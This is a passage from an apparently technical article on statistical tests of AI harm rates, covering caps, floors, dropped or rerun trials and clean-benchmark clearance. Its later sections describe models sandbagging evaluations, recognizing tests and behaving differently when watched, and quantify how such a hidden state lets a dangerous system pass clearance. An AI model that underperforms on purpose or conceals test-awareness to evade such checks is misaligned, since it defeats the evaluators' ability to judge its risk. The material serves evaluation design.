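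### Caps that depend on earlier results

An adaptive evaluator may choose the next task, and therefore its cap, after seeing earlier results. This is harmless if the 20 tasks are fixed in advance and the evaluator uses all of them, so that only the order changes. Each task can have its own ticket from the start, and the total number of live tickets is the same in any order. The false-positive rate is therefore still at most 4.1%, provided each task's cap holds wherever the task comes in the sequence.

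The Poisson binomial formula can give too many false positives if earlier results affect which tasks the evaluator uses next. Suppose some tasks have a cap of 0.1 and others are arithmetic questions with a cap of 0, because no answer to them could count as harmful. The evaluator starts with the first kind and switches to arithmetic as soon as the successes so far look significant. After 20 tasks, the evaluator puts the caps of the tasks used into the formula. The arithmetic questions don't affect the p-value, so it is the same as if the evaluation had ended at the switch. This evaluator therefore has the same 9.1% false-positive rate as one who tests after every trial.

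One valid alternative is to apply the highest available cap to every trial. With tasks at 0.05 and 0.15, this means a cap of 0.15 and a threshold of 7, which wastes much of the evidence from the stricter tasks. A betting test uses that evidence. The evaluator just replaces *p* with the cap for the current task:

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i (X_i - p_i)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i \le 1/p_i.$$

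Both *p*ᵢ and *λ*ᵢ may depend on anything that happened before trial *i*. If the caps hold, each bet is still fair or unfavorable, so the product is an e-process and the evaluator can still reject when it reaches 20.

Betting also gives more weight to successes that the claim makes less likely. Suppose the evaluator bets on a success rate of 0.3 for every task. A success then multiplies the money by 6 if the cap is 0.05 but only by 2 if it is 0.15. If all five successes come from the ten tasks capped at 0.05, the evaluator ends with 242 units and clearly rejects the claim. If they all come from the ten capped at 0.15, the evaluator ends with 0.57 units, too little to reject it. With the simple count, the evaluator would reject the claim in both cases.

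### When a score replaces a verdict

Many graders rate harmfulness on a scale. Suppose each trial gets a score between 0 and 1, and the developer claims that the next trial's expected score is at most 0.1, whatever happened in earlier trials. Yes-or-no outcomes are the special case in which every score is 0 or 1.

Binomial domination fails for these scores. A system that scores exactly 0.1 on every trial respects the claim and always totals 2 over 20 trials, while a binomial count reaches 2 in 61% of cases. *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method* (2015) uses the same constant scores to dismiss the problem of bounding the chance of a total at or below its mean, since that chance can be 1.

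Memory can also help an adversary, which it can't do with yes-or-no outcomes. Bierhorst (2014), in *A Robust Mathematical Model for Loophole-Free Clauser-Horne Experiments*, found this in a Bell test whose trials can move the running total by three different amounts. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible scores are 1, 1/3 and 0, and local hidden variables can average at most 2/3. A model that wants a high total has two useful ways to reach this mean:

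- a cautious trial, which scores 1 or 1/3 with equal probability
- a risky trial, which scores 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model has two trials left and needs 4/3 more. If it has to choose both in advance, its best plan is two cautious trials, which give it a 75% chance of reaching 4/3. If it can remember the first score, it can start with a cautious trial and then adapt. If the first trial scores 1, another cautious trial is certain to add the missing 1/3. If the first trial scores 1/3, the model needs 1 more, which a risky trial adds with probability 2/3. The overall chance of reaching 4/3 is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 83%.

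When a trial has only two outcomes, yes or no, its mean score is its probability of success, so an adversary at the cap has nothing left to choose. With three or more possible scores, the adversary can still choose the spread, and the best choice depends on whether the total so far is ahead or behind.

This affects totals well above the mean too. Suppose two trials each have a mean score of at most 0.1, and the target is a total of 1. Independent yes-or-no trials reach the target at most 19% of the time. An adversary can instead make the first score 0.9 with probability 1/9 and 0 otherwise. If the first score is 0.9, the second is always 0.1, which brings the total to 1. If the first score is 0, the second is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The adversary reaches the target 20% of the time, the most that Markov's inequality allows.

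### Testing a total score

Bierhorst calculates exact p-values by working backward from the last trial. At each possible running total, he finds the distribution that gives the adversary the best chance and uses that chance in the calculation for the preceding trial. In one simulated experiment, this gave a p-value of 0.0136, compared with 0.075 from a general inequality. An evaluator whose grader uses a short scale, such as 0, 1/2 and 1, can do the same calculation.

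For any scores between 0 and 1, *Bentkus's inequality* gives a bound that needs only the binomial tail. Elkouss and Wehner use it for Bell tests with more than two possible scores. If the total is *k* + *f*, where *k* is a whole number and *f* is the fraction left over, then

$$P(\text{total} \ge k+f) \le e \cdot P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) \ge k)^{1-f}\, P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) \ge k+1)^{f}.$$

The two powers interpolate between neighboring binomial tails, and the factor *e*, about 2.72, accounts for the extra freedom that graded scores give the adversary. For a total of exactly 5 in the running example, the bound is 2.72 × 4.3%, or 11.7%. The lowest total that rejects at the 0.05 level is 5.64, about two thirds of a success more than pass/fail scores require. If the trials have different caps on their mean scores, all fixed in advance, the average cap replaces *p*.

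Elkouss and Wehner point out that nobody knows whether *e* is the smallest factor that works, but that the smallest factor can't be below 2. This is because a constant score always reaches its mean, while in a long evaluation a binomial count with the same mean reaches it only slightly more than half the time.

The evaluator can avoid the extra factor by rounding each score at random. A score of 0.3 becomes a success with probability 0.3 and a failure otherwise. The chance of a success is then the mean score, which is at most *p* after every history, so the original binomial test applies with its threshold of 5. The 2019 survey *The Poisson binomial distribution* uses the same rounding to prove a general inequality for graded variables. However, two evaluators with identical scores could reach different verdicts. An evaluator who didn't like the verdict could also be tempted to round again,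 so it is best to fix the random numbers before the first trial.

Rounding is useful as a step in the argument, even if no one actually rounds the scores. If the scores add up to at least 5, the rounded count would reach 5 at least half the time, because the median of a sum of independent yes-or-no variables is never below its mean rounded down. A total of at least 5 is therefore at most twice as likely as at least 5 rounded successes. *Hoeffding's inequality for sums of weakly dependent random variables* (2015) makes the same argument with a weaker fact about medians, so it compares a total of *t* with a rounded count of *t* − 1.

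| Method, 20 trials with mean at most 0.1 | Bound for 5 | Bound for 6 | Lowest total that rejects at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rounding | 4.3% | 1.1% | 5 (after rounding) |
| Twice the binomial tail | 8.6% | 2.3% | 6 |
| Bentkus's inequality | 11.7% | 3.1% | 5.64 |

If every score of 0.5 or more counts as a success, the cap on successes is 0.2, because a system with a mean score of 0.1 can score exactly 0.5 on a fifth of its trials and 0 on the rest. The threshold then rises to 8.

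The betting test needs no change, because the expected value of its factor depends only on the mean score. With the earlier bet of 20/9, a score of 0.5 multiplies the money by 1.89.

### Which trials an evaluator may drop

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to discard a trial, such as a network failure or a corrupted file. The binomial test remains valid if the cap holds for the trials that are left:

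$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{history, trial kept}) \le p.$$

The safest way to ensure this is to decide whether a trial counts before the event that the cap concerns, as the Delft team did with its event-ready scheme. In an attack test, the evaluator can check that the server is responding and the files are in place before sending the prompt, then count every trial in which the prompt is sent.

Decisions made afterward are risky even when everyone is honest. A tester whose attack fails is likely to look for a technical fault, while one whose attack works has little reason to. Suppose the evaluator in the running example discards half of all failures as "technical errors" and runs new trials until 20 remain. If the system is exactly at the cap, the success rate among the remaining trials is

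$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.18,$$

and the false-positive rate rises from 4.3% to 29%.

Discarding failed trials raises the false-positive rate only if the evaluator replaces them with new trials or lowers the threshold to suit the smaller number of trials. If the evaluator does neither, the number of successes and the threshold of 5 stay the same, and so does the false-positive rate.

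Some claims do allow an evaluator to drop trials because of their outcomes. In Bierhorst's experiments, about 99.5% of trials detect nothing at either station. He discards these and others that don't affect the inequality under test. Under local hidden variables, a trial is no more likely to count for quantum mechanics than against it, whatever happened in earlier trials. So among the trials that count either way, the chance that a trial favors quantum mechanics is capped at 1/2.

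An evaluator can use the same reasoning to compare two versions of a model. Suppose the developer claims that, on any prompt and after any history, the new version is no more likely than the old one to give the only harmful answer. The evaluator runs both versions on each prompt and drops the ties, where both or neither gave a harmful answer. If the claim is true, the new version has at most a 1/2 chance of being the worse one in each remaining pair. With 20 such pairs, the evaluator rejects the claim if the new version is worse in at least 15.

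The evaluator has to fix the number of untied pairs in advance, though, not just the number of prompts. Otherwise, a run of ties after a lucky start would have the same effect as stopping early. If the prompts run out first, the evaluator can count the missing pairs as failures, as Bierhorst does in his proof.

### Timeouts, ungraded outputs and reruns

Whether a trial times out may be related to its outcome. Suppose a system takes a long time to refuse, so that 30% of failures time out and no successes do. If the evaluator replaces every trial that times out, the success rate of a system at the cap rises to 0.137 and the false-positive rate rises to 13%. If long harmful answers time out instead, replacing those trials lowers the success rate, and the test loses power.

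Having someone who hasn't seen the outputs decide which trials to drop helps only if the information they do see is unrelated to the outcome. A reviewer who sees only the running times could still remove most of the slow refusals.

The evaluator can allow for a small number of replacements by raising the cap. If the chance of losing a trial is at most *d*, whatever happened in earlier trials, the success rate among the remaining trials is at most *p*/(1 − *d*), even if every lost trial was a failure. Five successes in 20 trials reject any cap up to 0.104, so in the running example the evaluator can allow for a loss rate of just under 4%.

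Rerunning failed trials is worse than dropping half of them. An evaluator who reruns every failed attack once and records the better result raises the success rate from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the false-positive rate to 33%. Rerunning a trial is safe if the log shows that the prompt never reached the system. Otherwise, the rerun has to count as another trial.

A grader may also refuse to grade an output, perhaps because the output is too harmful under the grader's safety rules. Dropping such outputs could remove the successes the evaluator is looking for. A person should grade them, using the same definition of harm and without knowing how close the count is to the threshold.

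### A rule for missing outcomes

When a trial's outcome can't be recovered, the conservative rule is to count it as a failure and set the threshold by the number of trials started. The recorded number of successes then can't exceed the true number, so the false-positive rate stays at or below 4.3%, whatever caused the missing outcomes.

The same rule works for betting. The evaluator should multiply the money by the failure factor for each missing outcome, not leave it unchanged. If half of all failures went missing and the evaluator simply skipped them, then for a system at the cap, the expected money after the next trial would be

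$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.45 \times \tfrac{7}{9} + 0.45 \times 1 = 1.10$$

times its current value. The evaluator would expect a 10% profit per trial against a system that had done nothing wrong.

The rule reduces power. If three of the 20 outcomes are missing at random and the system yields 30% of the time, the chance of an alarm falls from 76% to 61%. The loss is larger when successes are more likely than failures to go missing, and a system that crashed halfway through every harmful answer would never trigger the alarm.

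If timeouts or crashes are common, it is therefore better to decide before the evaluation how they will count. The developer might agree to a cap of 0.15 on the chance that a trial ends either with a harmful output or without a usable result. Every trial then has an outcome, and the alarm threshold for 20 trials is 7. Without such an agreement, an evaluator with four harmful outputs and three missing outcomes can't raise the alarm, but should report that the true number of harmful outputs could be from 4 to 7.

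## Testing the opposite claim, that a dangerous success rate is low

The test in the running example can easily miss a bad system, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that a system is safe. A regulator who wants evidence of safety needs a test that assumes the system is dangerous and rejects that assumption only if the results are good enough. The mathematics is almost the same, but it relies on an assumption that is much harder to defend.

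### The theorem in reverse

The null hypothesis is now that each trial succeeds with probability at least *p*₀, whatever happened before. This lower limit is called a *floor*. A false positive is therefore a false clearance. If the floor holds for every trial and every history, then for every *k*

$$P(X_1 + \dots + X_n \le k) \;\le\; P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p_0) \le k).$$

We prove this by counting failures instead of successes. If the floor holds, each trial fails with probability at most 1 − *p*₀, whatever happened in earlier trials. Because the failure rate is capped, binomial domination applies, so *n* − *k* or more failures are no more likely than in *n* independent trials that each fail with probability 1 − *p*₀. Having at least *n* − *k* failures is the same as having at most *k* successes, which gives the result.

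With no successes, the bound is (1 − *p*₀)^*n*. For 20 trials and a floor of 0.1, it is 12%, so even zero successes in the running example wouldn't clear the system at the 0.05 level. The evaluator would need 29 trials without a success.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a system counts as dangerous if at least 1% of attempts succeed. The evaluator needs the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is at most 0.05, which is 299. If the evaluator wants to allow one success, the condition is

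$$0.99^n + n \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{n-1} \le 0.05,$$

and the smallest *n* is 473.

A simple approximation works for any small floor. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*₀)^*n* ≤ 0.05 gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0},$$

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*₀) is about −*p*₀. Read the other way, *n* trials without a success reject any floor above about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur credits to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

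| Floor | Trials needed, no successes | Rule of three | Trials needed, at most one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 30 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 | 47,437 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300,000 | 474,385 |

Requiring no successes clears a system in the fewest trials, but it fails many good systems. If trials are independent, a system with a success rate of 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 floor, passes a 299-trial test only 74% of the time. Allowing one success in 473 trials raises its chance of passing to 92%, and allowing two in 628 trials raises it to 97%.

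The evaluator has to choose between these tests in advance. If an evaluator plans for 299 clean trials but extends the evaluation to 473 trials after seeing a single harmful output, a dangerous system gets two chances to pass. The false clearance rate for a system exactly at the floor then rises to 7.6%.

Some practices that were safe in the cap test are unsafe here. Counting a missing outcome as a failure protected the developer in that test, but here it helps a dangerous system pass, so the evaluator should count it as a success. A grader that overlooks harmful outputs only reduced power in the cap test. Here, if it catches only 80% of them, a floor of 0.01 on harmful outputs becomes a floor of 0.008 on flagged ones, and the evaluator needs 373 clean trials instead of 299. Having a person check only the flagged outputs doesn't help, because the harmful outputs that the grader missed are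 among the unflagged ones.

### Clearing a system sooner

In a 2026 paper for ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat showing the absence of a dangerous capability as a test of this kind. They ask when *k* successes in *n* independent trials let an evaluator conclude that the true success rate is below a safety threshold *p*₀. They derive exact tests and power curves, corrections for testing several capabilities, and a sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

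The saving in trials is possible only in comparison with longer tests that allow a few successes. A test can't clear a system after only 298 trials with no successes, because a system at the floor of 0.01 produces that result slightly more than 5% of the time, which exceeds the test's error limit.

The *sequential probability ratio test* works like the betting test with a second stopping point. Suppose the evaluator bets on a success rate of 0.001 against the floor of 0.01. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. The evaluator clears the system when the money reaches 20 and gives up when it falls to 1/20. With no successes, the money reaches 20 at trial 332, and each success delays clearance by about 255 trials. For a system whose true rate is 0.001, the test takes about 420 trials on average, a third fewer than the 628-trial fixed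 test, which has about the same power.

The choice of 0.001 greatly affects how many trials are needed. If the evaluator bets on 0.005 instead, even a perfect record takes 595 trials to reach 20. Engineers who validate automated driving have the same difficulty. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) calls one published choice of the alternative arbitrary, although it strongly affects how much testing the method requires.

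Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume independent trials, but the trials in an adaptive evaluation aren't independent. The reversed theorem shows that their fixed test needs only a floor on each trial's success probability. The sequential test also needs only this floor, because a success probability above it makes the bet on failure worse than fair. So dependence alone doesn't invalidate either test, but an evaluator who drops the independence assumption has to justify the floor instead.

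An evaluation can easily be too small to support a claim of safety, and some of the reanalyzed published evaluations were. If the floor is 0.01, a system with exactly that success rate has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 trials.

### Why a floor is harder to justify than a cap

A cap covers every permitted attack, so any attack the evaluator picks has a success probability below it. But a system is dangerous if at least one attack works, and the evaluator may never try that one. In the earlier example, where one of ten attacks always works, an evaluator who tries only the other nine can run a million trials without a success.

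Rejecting the floor shows only that some trial had a success probability below *p*₀ after some history of earlier results. That is evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would have had a success probability of at least *p*₀ on every attack tried. The evaluator has to argue for this separately, because the number of successes can't establish it.

Each trial's success rate must stay at or above the floor given the earlier results, not just on average. Suppose that in 90% of evaluations, the system detects from the environment, before the first trial, that it is being tested, and refuses everything. In the other 10%, each attempt independently succeeds with probability 10%. Every trial then has an average success rate of 1%, but 299 trials pass without a success 90% of the time, compared with 5% if every trial had an independent 1% chance of success. The success rate meets the 1% floor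 on the first trial and then falls below it, because each failure makes it more likely that the system is refusing everything. After 20 failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 0.13%.

Similar prompts have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose an evaluator writes 300 prompts as 30 families of ten paraphrases, and the prompts in each family either all work or all fail. If each family has a 1% chance of working, the evaluator effectively has 30 trials, and the chance that no prompt works is 0.99³⁰, or 74%.

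| How the average rate of 0.01 arises | Chance of 300 failures in a row |
|---|---|
| Independent trials | 4.9% |
| 30 families of ten prompts that work or fail together | 74% |
| Hidden state: refuses everything 90% of the time, yields to 10% of attempts otherwise | 90% |
| Hidden state: refuses everything 99% of the time, yields to every attempt otherwise | 99% |

More trials would fix the problem in the second row if they came from new families. They would not help in the last two rows, because the same hidden state governs every trial.

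Random sampling can justify a floor on each trial's success rate when the claim is about a population of prompts. Suppose an evaluator is testing the claim that at least 1% of the prompts in a large population produce harmful outputs, and draws a new prompt at random for each trial. If the claim is true, each trial succeeds with probability at least 0.01 whatever happened earlier, provided the system responds to each prompt as it would outside the test. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that such sampling can certify a model's average performance on a fixed distribution without assuming anything about how the model works inside.

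### Attacks that are too weak

Most evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities try their best methods and hope these are good enough, rather than sampling from a known population. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example in which the initial methods weren't good enough. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities known as buffer overflows. With better *scaffolding* (the tools and instructions around the model) from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

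Suppose an evaluator had used the original set-up to test a floor of 0.5 and got 1 success in 20 trials, the expected number at a 5% success rate. The p-value would be 0.00002, which is very strong evidence against the floor. The evaluator would have cleared a model whose success rate with better tools was far above 0.5. A smaller alpha wouldn't prevent this, because the error comes from the set-up rather than from chance.

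Anthropic similarly acknowledges that, in its own audits, one model may fail less often than another partly because the auditors haven't found the version of the set-up most likely to make that model fail.

Kaur's remedy is a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Suppose the evaluator's attacks succeed on the control in 30 of 100 independent trials. The 97.5% lower confidence bound on the success rate is 0.21, and 16 failed attacks in 16 independent trials on the system under test are then enough to reject a success rate of 0.21 or higher at the 0.025 level. Together, the two steps have at most a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous system. This guarantee holds only if attacks would succeed on the system, if it is dangerous, at least as often as on the control. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how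 often their attacks succeed on them.

Barnett and Thiergart describe another argument that can support a floor, at least for misuse by people. If evaluators are better than any likely attacker at eliciting dangerous behavior, an attack that works for criminals should also work for the evaluators. Evaluators can gain this advantage by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task or by testing a version without safety training. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights, and it may not hold against attackers with a state's resources. The argument also doesn't cover a system that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator elicited.

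### Models that underperform

*Sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, reduces the power of a cap test for harmful outputs. In a test for clearance, it directly produces the failures that the evaluator counts in the system's favor.

Most of the evidence shows that models can deliberately underperform when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which researchers measured models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and then instructed the models to hit lower target scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to such instructions. The experiment shows that an evaluator can't rely on a model being too weak to underperform deliberately, but it doesn't show how often models do so without being asked.

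Someone could also train a model to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models. Some underperformed on evaluations under certain conditions, and the rest were decoys that kept their abilities but were meant to confuse a second team, which had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. Evaluators can use planted sandbaggers like these to measure how often their detection methods work, at least against the kinds of sandbagging that someone thought to plant.

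One method of detecting sandbagging tests against a floor on the success rate, which randomization justifies. Neuropsychologists use *symptom validity tests* to catch patients who fake memory problems. Each question has two possible answers, so someone who doesn't know the right one will still pick it half the time. A patient who scores far below half must know the answers and be avoiding them. If an evaluator randomly shuffles the two answers for each question, a model that makes no use of the correct answer has exactly a 0.5 chance of picking it, whatever happened before. Such a model has a 2.1% chance of getting 5 or fewer of 20 questions right, so a score that low is evidence of sandbagging.

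*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this pattern in small language models that had been told to underperform. The models favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the first of two shuffled answers gets about half of them right, so this test would not catch it. As with any test that rejects when the count is low, an ordinary score is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

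### Models that recognize a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that models can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes a hidden state that causes all trials to fail together less far-fetched. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions, chosen to suit that model, about each transcript. The score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

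The measure of ability was the *AUROC*, the probability that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a random transcript from real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models reached between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's closed family did best. These figures depend on details of the method, such as which model wrote the real-use transcripts, which accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores. Every judge tended to see transcripts from Claude models as real use.

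The experiment measures whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. Even that interpretation depends on the models answering honestly, which nobody has verified.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when their visible reasoning mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments that altered such remarks or compared runs with and without them. In open-weight reasoning models, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that the remarks had little effect on benchmark answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that they raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, on one safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less common. An evaluator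 therefore can't assume that an effect found for one model and benchmark will hold for another.

The absence of such remarks isn't reassuring either. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them extremely rare in its own tests, but considers it likely that models are sometimes aware of being tested without writing it down. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models that learned about evaluations in training may have behaved more safely as a result, even when they never mentioned a test.

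Li and colleagues note that a model might instead behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. This would make the system look more dangerous than it is, so the clearance test would lose power but stay valid.

Whether recognition varies from trial to trial matters most to the evaluator. Suppose a system recognizes each trial as a test with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and always refuses when it does. A floor of 0.01 in real use becomes 0.002 in the test, and the evaluator can compensate by running 1,497 clean trials instead of 299. If one feature of the test environment reveals every trial as a test, extra trials don't help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), citing a 2026 document from Anthropic, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because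 the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

### What a clean benchmark can show

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, defends large benchmarks against the view that they are nearly worthless, and calculates how much a test with no harmful outputs can establish. The table shows the chance that a system with a given harm rate produces no harmful outputs, which Kaur calls the probability of false certification. AdvBench, one of the best-known sets of harmful prompts, has 520, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

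| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

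Kaur also measures evidence by comparing two possible harm rates, one of them half the other. A clean record on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. When the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean record is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and a single harmful output would be stronger evidence than a clean record.

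These calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent and that the scoring rule stays fixed. The harm rates are also assumptions, since published estimates for the most advanced models are scarce. Kaur acknowledges that clusters of similar prompts make a clean record more likely for a dangerous system, and gives an example where the published figures don't show this effect. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged worse than a standard refusal. Treating the prompts as 328 trials gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so a reader can't work out the rate per response.

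Benchmark prompts also aren't a random sample of what users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This comparison covers ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble what attackers send. Without an argument that connects benchmark prompts to those sent in deployment, a clean benchmark record places no limit on the harm rate in deployment.

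### Common harms and worst cases

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on what an AI system can do, because better scaffolding or further training might always reveal more. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Position*, raise a similar objection to the claims that regulators ask tests to support, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They argue that behavioral tests can't verify such properties because these tests observe only a model's outputs. *Position* recommends that regulators ask for less from these tests, and that developers add evidence from inside the model where methods for obtaining it exist.

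The apparent contradiction with Kaur arises mostly because the two sides are discussing different quantities. Kaur's clean record puts an upper limit on an average rate for a given kind of prompt and way of scoring, while Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with the best result anyone could get from the system. Wu and colleagues support both positions mathematically, showing that random sampling can certify an average but also that a model can concentrate all its errors on a small set of inputs that the evaluator never tries. For broad classes of models, no practical number of tests can then distinguish perfect behavior from behavior with a few serious exceptions.

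Large benchmarks can therefore show that a harm is uncommon in a well-defined kind of use, if the prompts are a fair sample of that use and the model behaves the same way in the test as in that use. This is useful for harms that matter in proportion to how often they occur, such as bad medical advice to ordinary users. It is much less useful for assessing the risk from a persistent attacker. If 520 random prompts produce no harmful responses, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.57%, and at that rate 1,000 independent requests would have a 99.7% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

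For dangerous capabilities, clearing a system depends mainly on the argument for the floor. The UK AI Security Institute wants developers who claim that a system cannot cause serious harm to explain why their evaluation was sufficient, for example by showing that they guarded against sandbagging and weak elicitation. It finds such a claim convincing for systems that are far from dangerous, but less so as their results approach the danger threshold. A system that completes most steps of a difficult attack might need only a better prompt to be dangerous, whereas one that fails every step would have to be hiding a lot of ability.
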